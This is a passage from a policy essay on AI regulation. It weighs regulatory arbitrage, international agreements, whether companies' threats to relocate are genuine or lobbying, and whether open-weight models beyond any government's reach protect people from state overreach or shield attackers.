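Companies can play governments off against each other, and governments use AI rules to help their own industries. Lancieri (2025) describes in *AI regulation* how the resulting differences in rules let companies move to a more lenient country, which is called regulatory arbitrage, but also fragment the market, so a company that wants to sell everywhere has to comply with several sets of rules. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though he thinks the high stakes will also push governments towards isolation.

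A club of countries would reduce *d* by leaving developers fewer places to go. It could cover the strongest models with few members, because most of the developers of those models are American or Chinese. An agreement between the United States and China alone would reduce *d* more than one among dozens of other countries. China has already proposed export licences for the weights of some large models, so both governments are at least considering the necessary powers.

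Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because an AI-assisted attack would threaten China too. That seems more realistic than a common policy on all powerful AI, especially as he also wants to deny China the chips it needs to catch up. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect that an American testing regime was also meant to keep China behind. Even a successful agreement would cover only future releases.

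Governments can regulate AI at home without waiting for a treaty. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate it better domestically without stifling competition. If they are right, Congress has more reason to fear that foreign developers will catch up whatever it does than that American developers will leave.

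### Are warnings of departure forecasts or lobbying?

A company that dislikes a rule has a reason to warn that developers will leave, even if it doesn't expect them to. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks AI companies' promises have changed with the political mood. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision, and much of the industry was fighting California's SB 1047. Opponents of the bill presented a choice between safety rules and innovation, and members of Congress repeated the argument to the governor.

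People raised similar doubts about the July 2026 letter on open weights, which warned that restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* pointed out that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta's hosted Muse Spark came close. OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, so self-interest can't fully explain the letter's support unless they also expected to gain from open models or from looking generous.

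Some warnings come from people other than companies with something to lose. Dean Ball made his in 2024, before he worked for OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, saw the July letter as an attempt to prevent limits on open weights, but thought the concern reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

Companies that ask for regulation face the same suspicion. When Amodei called for a government power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow do protect those companies from competition. But Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to large companies, so the accusation is weaker against those rules than against tests that every capable model must pass.

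A company's warning that it will leave if a rule passes may be both self-interested and true, but lawmakers can learn little from it when bluffing is easy. Suppose 10 out of 100 companies would really leave. All ten say so, but so do 54 of the other 90, because a warning is easy to make and may stop the rule. Only 10 of the 64 warnings, or about 16%, are genuine. If warnings were hard enough to make that only nine companies bluffed, more than half would be genuine.

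Companies' actions are therefore better evidence of whether they would leave than the statements they sign. Meta gave up some European users when it withheld Llama models from the EU in 2024, although it may have hoped to put pressure on regulators. When American regulators sued Coinbase, it stayed and lobbied. A developer's threat to leave would be more credible if it had leased offices abroad or could show investors a plan to stop hosting its models. Lawmakers could also ask companies which duty would make them leave and what change would persuade them to stay. A company that really expects to leave should be able to answer, and Congress could later check whether the predicted departures happened.

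### Is an AI system that nobody can stop a danger or a safeguard?

The designs above mostly assume that it is bad for AI to escape a government's reach. Some supporters of open weights disagree, because they think the government itself might be the danger. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the Trump administration's approach to regulation as broad executive discretion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the government's testing framework voluntary "in name only". A government with this much discretion could punish a company for its politics or switch off a model that the government's critics rely on.

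The open-weights letter, which Microsoft hosts, makes the related argument that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. It says private copies would keep working if a company failed or came under government pressure.

For people outside the United States, the June shutdown made this fear concrete. Kohli (2026) argues in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, an Indian opinion piece, that the shutdown is a reason to want AI that no foreign government can turn off. Christakis replies in *The Anthropic episode* that the order probably reflected a security concern and was not a deliberate weapon against Europe or other allies. He may well be right, but a business that lost its model needed a backup whatever the motive.

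Amodei counters with an example from biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Private copies, which protect dissidents from censorship, would also let an attacker keep using the model. If one attacker can do more harm than many defenders can prevent, the model is dangerous because nobody can withdraw it.

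Open weights are also a limited defence against a powerful state. A government with large data centres can run far more copies of a model than its critics can, and it can keep its best models secret. Its critics would still be better off with a downloaded model than with none.

Users can get much of the protection against sudden shutdowns even if governments can stop the most dangerous models. A newspaper or hospital that fears a shutdown needs a good backup, perhaps an older open-weight model on its own servers, or services in two countries. It probably doesn't need a model that can find thousands of software flaws. A government could leave ordinary open-weight models alone and keep the power to stop a few exceptionally dangerous ones, which is close to what Amodei proposes.

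But somebody has to decide which models are exceptionally dangerous, and an abusive government could misuse that decision as easily as a shutdown order. Anthropic's framework is meant to prevent this with independent evaluators, fixed grounds for action and quick access to a court. People who trust those institutions can accept a narrow power to stop AI, but people who expect a government to ignore its courts will want copies of models that it can't reach, even if some criminals get the same protection.
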